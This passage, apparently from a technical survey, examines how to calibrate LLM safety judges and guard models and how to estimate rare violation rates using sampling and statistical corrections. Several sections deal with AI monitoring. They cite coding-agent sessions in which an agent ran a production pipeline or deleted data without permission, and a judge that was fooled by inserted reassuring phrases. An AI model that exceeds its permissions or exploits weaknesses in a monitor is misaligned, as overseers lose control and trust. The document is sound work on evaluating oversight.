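In the audit, Liu and colleagues tried three ways to repair the scores without retraining the guards. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest and applied it to every benchmark. This helped only a little. Llama-Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 0.285 to 0.263, but MD-Judge's on responses rose from 0.114 to 0.145. Fitting the temperature on 100 examples from the same source as the test set worked better. On WildGuardMix's prompts, this lowered Llama-Guard's ECE from 0.286 to 0.199, while fitting on XSTest lowered it only to 0.260.

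Contextual calibration needs no labels. The evaluator gives the judge an input without content, such as a space, and records the probability of each verdict. The evaluator then divides the judge's verdict probabilities on each real input by the recorded ones and rescales the results to sum to one. This multiplies the odds of a violation by the same factor for every input. Llama-Guard2 gave a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so its factor is $98.9/1.1$, or about 90.

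Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts, where it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards. Whether it helped on a particular benchmark depended heavily on the share of violations. The table shows ECE before and after:

| Guard | "Safe" on a blank prompt | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 0.338 → 0.587 | 0.198 → 0.390 | 0.063 → 0.001 |
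| Llama-Guard2 | 98.9% | 0.137 → 0.394 | 0.159 → 0.228 | 0.303 → 0.148 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4% | 0.302 → 0.156 | 0.205 → 0.095 | 0.505 → 0.587 |

Contextual calibration raises every score for the first two guards, which helps on a set of violations and hurts where most prompts are safe. It lowers every score for Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which has the opposite effect. An average over seven benchmarks, two of which contain only violations, is therefore a poor guide to how the method would perform on live traffic. If the original judge in the running example had Llama-Guard2's bias on blank input, contextual calibration would raise its low group's score from 0.005 to 0.31. Its scores would then add up to about 3,300 violations instead of 100.

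Batch calibration instead divides the judge's probability for each verdict by its average over a batch of unlabelled items. This pushes the scores towards an even split between the two verdicts, whatever the real mix. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is a violation, it raised Llama-Guard3's ECE from 0.076 to 0.249. In the running example, the original judge's scores average 0.01635, so batch calibration would multiply the odds of every score by about 60, and the corrected scores would add up to about 2,500 violations. When violations are rare, neither method can replace labelled examples from live traffic.

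### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose models and guard models on the same items. The test has about 1,400 items, with 198–200 from each of seven benchmarks, and about half are violations. The items include prompts, replies, dialogues, statements about social groups and descriptions of immoral acts. For each item, the model chose between two lettered answers, flag or not flag, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also calculated a confidence from the probabilities of the two letters.

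To check the benchmark labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. Their agreement with the original labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.89 and 0.87 respectively. Agreement was lowest on Aegis, at 0.68 and 0.61.

The main comparison covers six open-weight models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Hu leaves the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, out of the ranking because it was run only once and at mixed numerical precision. Among the five ranked models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but it missed 54% of the violations. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite mistake and flagged 85% of the compliant items. OLMo looks even better when ECE is calculated from stated confidence, with a score of 0.040.

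Hu also computed ECE separately by true class, and OLMo's was 0.310 on violations and 0.063 on compliant items. This split shows how the overall figure arises, although, as explained earlier, it doesn't test calibration. Half the difference between the two figures is 0.124, very close to the overall ECE of 0.127, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy must run mostly in opposite directions. OLMo was too confident on violations and not confident enough on compliant items.

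All six models were overconfident overall on the balanced set. Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half the items and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell from 0.125–0.368 to 0.035–0.118. Scaling did not change the verdicts or the ranking of items by confidence, so misses, false alarms and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) also stayed the same.

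OLMo's confidence was also a poor guide to which items needed review. When the least confident half of the items went to reviewers, its error rate fell only from 32% to 25% on the rest. Gemma-2-9B's fell from 17% to 8%, although its ECE was higher than OLMo's. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the letter probabilities for every model, but its AURC was worse, so it was less useful for choosing what to review.

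### The same judges at a 1% base rate

Hu's two class-specific figures are enough to work out what ECE would be if violations were rare. In each bin, the overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps for the two classes, which may partly cancel. At base rate $b$, ECE therefore lies between

$$(1-b)\,\text{ECE}_{\text{compliant}} - b\,\text{ECE}_{\text{violations}} \quad\text{and}\quad (1-b)\,\text{ECE}_{\text{compliant}} + b\,\text{ECE}_{\text{violations}}$$

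This assumes that the items within each class stay the same. For OLMo at a base rate of 1%, the upper limit is $0.99 \times 0.063 + 0.01 \times 0.310$, or about 0.065, and the lower limit is 0.059. Its ECE would fall by half without any change to the model, which would still miss 54% of the violations. The last two columns of the table give the results of this calculation and the usual precision formula for all six models.

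| Model | Violations missed | Compliant items flagged | ECE, balanced | ECE at 1% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7% | 18.6% | 0.126 | 0.17 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 27.2% | 0.168 | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 15.1% | 0.195 | 0.14 | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 40.3% | 0.197 | 0.32 | 2.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% | 0.127 | 0.06 | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 84.8% | 0.368 | 0.72 | 1.1% |

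When violations are rare, a judge's ECE is almost equal to its ECE on compliant items, which is low for judges that flag little and high for judges that flag a lot. ECE therefore doesn't always fall as violations become rarer. Gemma had a lower ECE than Qwen2.5-7B on the balanced set, but if 1% of items were violations, its ECE would be nearly twice Qwen2.5-7B's.

The precision figures are very low. Among 10,000 responses with 100 violations, OLMo would flag 46 violations and 970 compliant responses. The figures may underestimate precision on live traffic, which probably has fewer of the harmless but harmful-looking items that some of the benchmarks deliberately include. If OLMo's false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 9.8%, its precision would be 32%.

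Temperature scaling on the balanced set would not calibrate these flags. A flag has a score of at least 0.5 at any temperature, but fewer than one flag in 20 would be right. OLMo's accuracy would rise from 68% to 90% because most items would be compliant, so a temperature that matched its confidence to the lower accuracy would probably make its confidence in passes too low.

### Which judge is cheapest?

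Hu compares the six models' costs with the formula

$$R = (1-b)\,f + b\,c\,m$$

where $f$ is the false-alarm rate, $m$ the miss rate and $c$ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The comparison covers base rates from 1% to 50% and values of 1, 5 and 10 for $c$. OLMo is the cheapest at a 1% base rate for all three costs, and at 5% and 10% when the two errors cost the same. Gemma is the cheapest when half the items are violations and a miss costs ten times as much. Qwen2.5-32B is the cheapest in the other nine cases.

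However, the comparison leaves out the option of passing everything without a judge, which has an expected loss of $bc$. At a 1% base rate with $c = 10$, that is 0.10, compared with 0.15 for OLMo. Passing everything has a lower loss than OLMo in all five cases that OLMo wins. At a 1% base rate, OLMo does better than passing everything only when $c$ exceeds about 21, and Qwen2.5-32B does better than OLMo at those values. The same pattern holds at every other base rate, so OLMo is never the best choice if passing everything is an option.

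The dedicated guards do better than the general-purpose models. On the six benchmarks that fit their purpose, the four guards that Hu tested flagged between 3.8% and 18.7% of compliant items, while the general-purpose models averaged 32.9%. The guards' ECE was also lower, at 0.076 to 0.178 against an average of 0.205. At a 1% base rate, Llama Guard 3 would have a precision of 12% and would do better than passing every item once $c$ exceeded about 7. But it missed 34.5% of the violations, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%. The training data for two of the guards overlaps the benchmarks, which may have inflated their results.

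*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors of misbehaviour, also found that monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). Asking monitors to quote evidence made some of them flag far more harmless cases.

Error rates can also depend on trivial details of the prompt. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On the set of immoral acts, the swap cut OLMo's miss rate from 80% to 2% and raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instruction had much less effect. The rates in the table therefore describe each model with one prompt, in English and on single exchanges. Most of the models are also small and much less capable than the best current models.

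### Newer guards

More recent guards have lower calibration errors on common test sets. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. LLaDA-Guard scores how well the text fits each verdict, whereas most guards predict a verdict from the text. The study also counts wrong verdicts given with confidence above 0.9. Qwen3Guard was among the best at classification but had many more of these errors. The count is useful for finding confident misses if the evaluator reports it separately for violations. When violations are rare, these misses would be a tiny share of all items.

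Training guards to give the same verdict on paraphrases also improves their calibration. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), such training cut the ECE of two Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35–40%, but their ECE was still between 0.23 and 0.29.

Guards that reason before answering may not produce usable scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a reasoning guard with one that outputs only a label. The label-only guard had an ECE of 0.043, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 0.015. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1. Its reasoning has probably settled the answer before it outputs the verdict word, so the probabilities of the two possible words no longer reflect how uncertain the verdict is.

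A team can hardly adjust the threshold of such a guard. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its recall fell to about a tenth of its earlier level. Even if the guard had caught every violation before, its precision would now be only about 9% when 1% of cases are violations.

Faulkner and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct, but these were not well calibrated on datasets outside their training data either. The best combination had an average ECE of 0.206 across 13 such datasets.

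Errors in the reference labels affect all these results. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed violations that its guard had apparently missed on public benchmarks and judged 77% to be harmless items with wrong labels. The guard's developers had an interest in that conclusion, but labels are uncertain in other tests too. In *PreAct-Bench*, human annotators rated from 0 to 5 how unethical an agent's behaviour was, and their agreement coefficient was only 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement. When people disagree that much about the labels, a judge can appear well calibrated only if its scores reflect the disagreement.

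### Judging broad principles

Some rules set broad standards rather than list forbidden content. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tests judges on two such principles from Britain's financial regulator. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other, part of the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The benchmark contains 168 invented cryptoasset promotions, of which 100 are ordinary cases and the rest are paraphrases, borderline cases and attempts to fool the judge.

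The main judge, gpt-oss-120b, had an ECE of 0.22 to 0.27 because its confidences were too extreme. Platt scaling on 20 of the ordinary promotions lowered this to 0.04 for the first principle and 0.10 for the second. But with only about 40 test promotions per principle, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.04 if all its confidences were 0.9, and more if they varied. Scaling did reduce the error, but the test was too small to measure how much remained.

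On the second principle, the judge was right on only 74% of ordinary cases, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.98. It ranked the promotions almost perfectly, so a different cut-off would have avoided most of its errors.

Sarkar then inserted reassuring phrases into promotions that still broke the principle, such as a statement that the client could afford to lose everything. The judge's accuracy on the Consumer Duty fell from 74% to 27%. If its cut-off is 0.5, its confidence in each verdict is at least 0.5, so its ECE on these promotions must have been at least 0.23, however well it was calibrated on ordinary ones. A second judge from another developer often disagreed with the first on the altered texts (kappa 0.16).

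The evidence is limited. Only 28 promotions across both principles contained inserted phrases. The model used as the main judge also wrote the promotions, and only Sarkar checked the labels. Also, people who want to get around a rule will adapt to the judge, so calibration on past violations may not hold for new ones.

### Severity scores from frontier models

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Sixteen judges read 2,904 records of AI coding sessions. A language model had altered the sessions to insert failures such as exposed passwords, ignored instructions or unauthorised deletions. The judges rated each failure's severity from 1 to 10.

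"Calibration" here means agreement with reference severities, not with the frequency of violations. A breach that is trivial but certain should get a severity of 2 and a probability of 1. To turn severities into probabilities, an evaluator would have to measure the share of sessions at each severity that really broke the rule.

Opus 4.8's ranking was closest to the reference ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The judges' scores differed more than their rankings. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline without permission. The reference severity was 8, while Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another session, an agent stored a token that was public by design. The reference severity was 2, while GPT-5.5 gave it 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1. With an alert threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would have reported both sessions, while Sonnet 4.6 and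 Gemini 3.1 Pro would have reported neither.

Averaging the scores from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 raised the rank correlation to 0.91 and lowered the average error to 0.85 points. Asking one model repeatedly helped much less, because it tends to repeat the same bias. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other (0.93) more than either did with the reference, so a second judge from the same developer may miss many of the same violations as the first.

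The reference severities came from other language models that knew about the inserted failures. Apollo Research refined that process until it matched its staff's views in 99 of 100 cases, but acknowledges that a judge can still score well by sharing the reference models' biases. The researchers also chose how many failures to insert and how severe to make them, so the results don't show how many false alarms these judges would raise when nearly every session is harmless.

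### Rare failures in production

A limited search of arXiv in October 2026 found no study of whether current frontier judges give calibrated probabilities on naturally rare violations, though it could have missed one. One obstacle is that the APIs of many reasoning models hide token probabilities, so Hu could not compute a token-based ECE or AURC for GPT-5.4-mini. Stated confidence is still available, but a scale from 1 to 10 is too coarse for rare violations.

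The closest study is *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 judges that check an educational AI system for different faults. It uses "calibration" to mean improving the judges' instructions and setup, not their probabilities. After these changes, the median judge flagged 0.04% of 2,482 unlabelled cases. Before the changes, a single judge flagged 7.7% on average.

The developers read the flags of the three judges that still flagged the most. All 20 flags for incomplete answers were false alarms, while all 16 flags for badly formed answers and all 14 for answers cut short were correct. The three judges had similar flag rates, between 0.56% and 0.81%, so a low flag rate alone is no evidence that the remaining flags are right.

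The study has no comparable figure for recall, because nobody labelled the cases that the judges passed. Instead, the developers tested the judges on 570 invented cases with severe faults, and each judge caught every fault it was tested on. If the cases were spread evenly, each judge had about 27. A judge that misses 10% of such faults would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time, and real faults are probably less obvious than invented severe ones.

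## How many labelled violations are needed, and how should they be sampled?

In the running example, all 10,000 responses have correct labels. A real team can usually label only a few hundred or a few thousand, and the precision of its recall estimate depends on how many of those are violations. A random sample of 1,000 responses contains about 10 violations. If the judge flags 4 of the 10, its estimated recall is 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 17% to 69%.

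For an estimated recall $\hat r$ measured on $v$ violations, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2v} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{v}+\frac{z^2}{4v^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{v}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The 990 compliant responses in the sample don't enter the formula. They measure the false-alarm rate, which six wrong flags would put between 0.3% and 1.3%.

| Violations labelled | Interval if the judge catches 40% | Random labels needed at a 1% base rate | At 0.1% |
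|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% to 69% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 28% to 54% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 31% to 50% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 35% to 45% | 40,000 | 400,000 |

Checking a very good judge takes fewer labelled violations. If the judge catches 29 violations out of 29, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of violations. Finding 29 violations by random sampling still takes about 2,900 labels at a 1% base rate.

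The same limit applies to measuring the base rate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, study how platforms could meet an EU requirement to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. To estimate a rate to within 20% of its value, a platform needs 865 random labels if the rate is 10%, 9,508 if it is 1%, and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. The largest sample is more than 100 times the size of the smallest, but each would contain between 86 and 96 violations.

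### Sampling by score group

A team can find more violations for the same effort by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring responses. If a score group holds $N_h$ responses and the team labels $n_h$ of them at random, each labelled response gets the weight $w_i = N_h/n_h$, the inverse of its chance of selection. The weighted estimates are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i\,d_i}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i} \qquad \text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i(s_i-y_i)^2 \qquad \text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b\Big|\sum_{i\in b} w_i(y_i-s_i)\Big|$$

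where $y_i$ is 1 for a violation, $s_i$ is the score, $d_i$ is 1 if the judge flagged the response, and $b$ runs over the bins.

Suppose the team labels 600 responses: all 100 in the high group, all 200 in the middle group and 300 of the 9,700 in the low group. It will find about 51 violations, compared with 6 in a random sample of 600. It will also learn the exact precision of the flags and that a score of 0.85 should have been 0.40.

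Recall remains very uncertain, because half of the violations are in the low group and each labelled response there stands for 32. The estimates depend on how many violations happen to turn up among those 300 labels:

| Violations found in the low group | Chance | Recall | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 80% | 0.0056 | 0.0114 |
| 1 | 33% | 49% | 0.0088 | 0.0081 |
| 2 | 26% | 35% | 0.0120 | 0.0081 |
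| 3 | 13% | 27% | 0.0152 | 0.0114 |
| True value | | 40% | 0.0105 | 0.0067 |

A group can still contain violations when a sample of 300 labels finds none. If the group's violation rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no violations about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%, or 97 missed violations. Recall could then be anywhere from 27% to 80%. ECE is too high in every row of the table because it is biased upward in small samples.

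### Dividing the labels between groups

For a fixed number of labels, the estimate of total violations is most precise when each group's share of the labels is proportional to $N_h\sigma_h$. $N_h$ is the group's size, and $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ is the standard deviation of the labels in a group with violation rate $p_h$. This product is 695 for the low group, 44 for the middle group and 49 for the high group, so the low group should get 88% of the labels.

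| 600 labels | Low | Middle | High | Standard error, number of violations | Standard error, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 582 | 12 | 6 | 39 | 19 points |
| All higher-scored responses | 300 | 200 | 100 | 39 | 16 points |
| Proportional to $N_h\sigma_h$ | 530 | 33 | 37 | 31 | 13 points |

Labelling all the higher-scored responses finds eight times as many violations as random sampling, but estimates the total number of violations no better. The best division of labels between higher- and lower-scored responses matches the precision of a random sample with about 37% fewer labels, but the 95% interval for recall still extends roughly 26 percentage points either side of 40%.

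The team doesn't know the violation rates in advance. Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each group and using the results to divide the remaining labels. They add one imaginary violation and one imaginary compliant item to each pilot, so that a group with no violations in its pilot still gets some of the remaining labels. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) instead estimates the spread in each group from the automatic rater's confidence. The original judge's scores would work well for this despite their miscalibration, giving the low group 86% of the labels. But if the judge had scored that group at 0.0001, it would get less than half of the labels, and the estimate of missed violations would be less precise.

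Wei and colleagues tried their method on six Reddit forums, looking for personal attacks among comments that were still visible. They labelled 400 comments per forum, 50 from each of eight equal-sized score bins, and calculated that sampling this way would cut the labels needed for 20% precision by 15% to 42%. For the legal-advice forum, they report that moderators had caught 83.6% of attacks, with an interval from 81% to 86%. That interval looks far too narrow. Only six of the 400 comments (1.5%) were attacks, and a Wilson interval for that proportion would put the share caught between about 70% and 92%. Stratification would narrow this only a little. The 83.6% is also an upper limit, because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack.

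### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each item its own chance of selection instead of one rate per group. The system at Pinterest that Dobi and colleagues described in February 2026 draws a new sample every day, using the weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\,\nu}\,(s_j^{\,\gamma}+\varepsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views of item $j$ and $s_j$ is a risk score from a separate model. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and both are 1 in production. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps every item's chance above zero. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, $p_i$:

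$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i\,y_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}$$

Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. An inaccurate risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a score that was badly out of date, the interval widened by 63% while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

Favouring high scores too strongly can widen the interval. In another simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%. At $\gamma = 4$, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

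With the original judge's scores, even $\gamma = 1$ favours high scores too strongly. In 600 draws with replacement, about 131 would be violations, but on average fewer than one would come from the low group, and each one that did would count as 55 violations in the estimated total. The standard error of that total would be 52 violations, compared with 41 for uniform draws, which would contain only 6 violations. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it would be 33. The error is smallest when the chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the true violation rate, so 0.5 is the right exponent for a calibrated score. Higher exponents worked in the Pinterest simulation because its artificial violations had an average score of 0.8 and few scored near zero.

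These methods are hard to use with very few labels. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that earlier stratified methods needed hundreds or thousands of labels, and proposes importance sampling that adapts as labels come in.

### Errors in the labels

Collecting more labels doesn't correct consistent labelling errors. Suppose a labeller correctly marks every violation but also marks 1% of compliant responses as violations. In the running example, that adds 99 false violations to the 100 real ones, and all but two or three of the false ones are in the low group.

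| Measure | Correct labels | 1% of compliant responses mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 199 |
| Recall | 40% | 20% |
| Precision | 40% | 41% |
| Brier score | 0.0105 | 0.0202 |
| ECE | 0.0067 | 0.016 |

The judge appears to miss about 158 violations instead of 60, and the low group's score appears to be three times too low when it was almost exactly right. Only precision is nearly unaffected, because the flagged group contains just 60 compliant responses. The opposite error distorts the estimates less. If the labeller missed 10% of violations at random, the estimated recall would stay at 40%.

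An error rate of 1% is realistic for a single reviewer. Dobi and colleagues compared trained reviewers' labels with labels that policy experts had agreed on. Using the majority vote of three reviewers lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, so a single reviewer's rate must have been at least that high. Their test items may have been harder than ordinary traffic, where most content is obviously harmless.

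Majority voting on every item triples the number of labels. Having a second person check only the items that the first marked as violations takes far fewer. In the example, this adds 199 labels, and about one false violation would remain if the two people's errors were independent. They often won't be, since both may misjudge the same borderline cases. The second person should check both the violations that the judge flagged and those it passed. If the team rechecks only the judge's apparent misses, it will remove labelling errors that count against the judge and keep those that favour it.

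### The Rogan–Gladen correction

When a judge, or a language model acting as labeller, counts violations, a team can correct the count if it knows the judge's recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$. At base rate $b$, the judge flags a share $a$ of all responses, made up of caught violations and false alarms. Solving for $b$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

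$$a = r\,b + f\,(1-b) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \frac{a-f}{r-f}$$

At a cut-off of 0.1, the original judge flags 3% of responses, with a recall of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 2.53%. The correction gives $(0.03 - 0.0253)/(0.50 - 0.0253)$, or about 1%, which matches the true base rate.

The correction works well when violations are common but can be unreliable when they are rare. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used it to adjust an observed rate of 26.1% to 26.5%. The detector caught 82.5% of the flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones, or 5.8%. If only 1% of add-ons were flawed, a detector with those error rates would flag 6.6% of them, and about 88% of the flags would be false. Since 8 errors in 137 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 3% to 11%, the corrected estimate could range from below zero to 4.5%.

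When violations are rare, the numerator $a - f$ is the difference between two small and similar numbers, so a slight error in $f$ can change it completely. With a cut-off of 0.5, the original judge flags 1% of responses. A sample of 1,000 compliant responses would contain about 6 false alarms on average. If it happened to contain 3, the corrected base rate would be 1.8%, and if it contained 10, the corrected rate would be zero. The denominator then multiplies every error by $1/(r-f)$, which is about 2.5 for this judge. The approximate variance is

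$$\text{Var}(\hat b) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\hat a) + b^2\,\text{Var}(\hat r) + (1-b)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat f)}{(r-f)^2}$$

Suppose the team measures the judge's flag rate $a$ on 10,000 responses, its recall $r$ on 100 violations and its false-alarm rate $f$ on 1,000 compliant responses. If the true base rate is 1%, the estimated base rate has a standard error of 0.68 percentage points, and uncertainty in $f$ accounts for 83% of the variance. The team therefore needs many labelled compliant responses to estimate the base rate, in addition to the many labelled violations it needs to estimate recall.

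Estimates below zero occur in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets its corrected rates to zero whenever the classifier flags fewer than 3.2% of items, which is its estimated false-alarm rate. A reported zero there could mean a small rate that the method can't detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge that flags nothing. The correction then has no flags to scale up, so the paper concludes that a team can't bound the true rate without human labels. If human labels had shown that the judge's recall was 0.40, zero flags in 10,000 responses would put the true rate below about 0.075%, but a judge that flags nothing may well have a recall of zero.

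Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate. They correct it when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. Before launching a measurement, they compare the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. After launch, they send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. They use the same sampling design and weights for this part because error rates on a convenient test set may differ from those on widely viewed content.

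Their threshold is sensible but hard to check when violations are very rare. If the measured rate is 0.1%, the false-alarm rate has to stay below 0.01%, and confirming that would take about 30,000 labelled compliant items with no false alarms. The rule also requires the correction when false alarms make up most of the flags, which is when the correction is least stable. Reducing the false alarms is a better solution, and Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts for this. *ScopeBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents stay within authorised limits, reports corrected rates only as a sensitivity analysis beside its main results.

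### Is a corrected judge better than human labels alone?

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate that accounts for the uncertainty in all three inputs. The method adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which keeps the interval from being too narrow in small samples. In simulations with a recall of 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 and 200 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever the true rate was.

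A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose the original judge rates all 10,000 responses and people label a random 1,000 of them. They find 10 violations, of which the judge flagged 4, and the judge also flagged 6 responses that were not violations. The interval for the corrected base rate is 0% to 2.3%. The interval from the human labels alone is narrower, at 0.5% to 1.8%.

Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If the judge is right with the same probability $q$ on both classes and can rate unlimited unlabelled responses, the corrected judge has a lower variance than human labels alone only if

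$$b(1-b) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

At a base rate of 1%, $q$ has to be at least 99.04%, and at 0.1% about 99.9%. Roughly, the judge's error rate must be lower than the base rate. The original judge falls far short of that, so a team using the correction would need about 52,000 random labels to estimate the base rate to within 20%, compared with 9,508 without it. In a conference poster, Lee and colleagues report that no judge they evaluated on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was yet accurate enough to be in the favourable region, even though win rates near 50% are the easiest case for the method.

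The team can improve the correction by changing the mix of labels. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing labels between the classes, the team in the example would label about 10 compliant responses per violation, instead of the 99 in a random sample. The rule assumes that both error rates are small, and for a judge that misses 60% of violations the best ratio is closer to 16 to 1. However, the team does not know the true classes before labelling, and choosing responses because the judge flagged them would inflate the judge's measured recall unless the team weights them.

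Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

$$\hat b = \bar y + \lambda\,(a - a_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of violations in the labelled sample, $a_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of that sample the judge flags, and $a$ is the share it flags overall. If $a_{\text{lab}}$ is higher than $a$, the formula lowers the estimate. The basic version sets $\lambda$ to 1, while a tuned version uses the value that minimizes the estimate's variance.

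Chen and colleagues prove that the basic version has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that for yes-or-no labels no standard method beats the tuned version in large samples. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, too wide to be of much use, while the tuned version's were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Chen and colleagues' simulations used base rates of 10% and above, so they don't directly cover rare violations.

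For the original judge, the basic version would have a variance 21% higher than human labels alone, and the tuned version's would be about 16% lower. Using the three scores instead of the flags also lowers it by about 16%. That limit equals the recalibrated judge's Brier skill score of 0.16, because both measure the share of the variation in the labels that the scores explain. Under random sampling, a judge that can't recognise half of the violations saves little labelling, however well a team combines its output with human labels. Choosing which responses to label, as in the 600-label example, saves more.

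### Continuous scores and changing base rates

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use the judge's full score. They fit a calibration curve to a small labelled sample with isotonic regression, apply it to all the scores and average the results. They tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five model configurations, using GPT-5 to supply the reference labels. With 5% of the responses labelled, the method ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Intervals that treated the raw judge scores as correct contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The test measured general answer quality, so it doesn't show how the method performs on rare outcomes.

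This kind of fitted curve, like prediction-powered inference, depends on the class balance of the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues show that such methods become biased if the base rate changes after labelling, but that Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased as long as recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. In the next table, the team labelled its sample when the base rate was 1%, and then one of two things changed.

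| Estimate from the old labels | Violations double | False-alarm rate rises from 0.6% to 1.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, uncorrected | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Prediction-powered, basic | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Average recalibrated score | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| True base rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is right if violations have doubled, but badly wrong if the judge has instead started to raise more false alarms. The tuned and recalibrated estimates are close when false alarms rise, but they detect only about a sixth of the increase when violations really double. No formula can distinguish the two changes from the flags alone.

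This kind of change is likely when a team reuses labels from one model to evaluate another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured recall minus the false-alarm rate for judges marking exam answers as correct or incorrect. With Mistral Large as the judge on biology questions, the difference was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using one Rogan–Gladen correction for both models could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing any correction.

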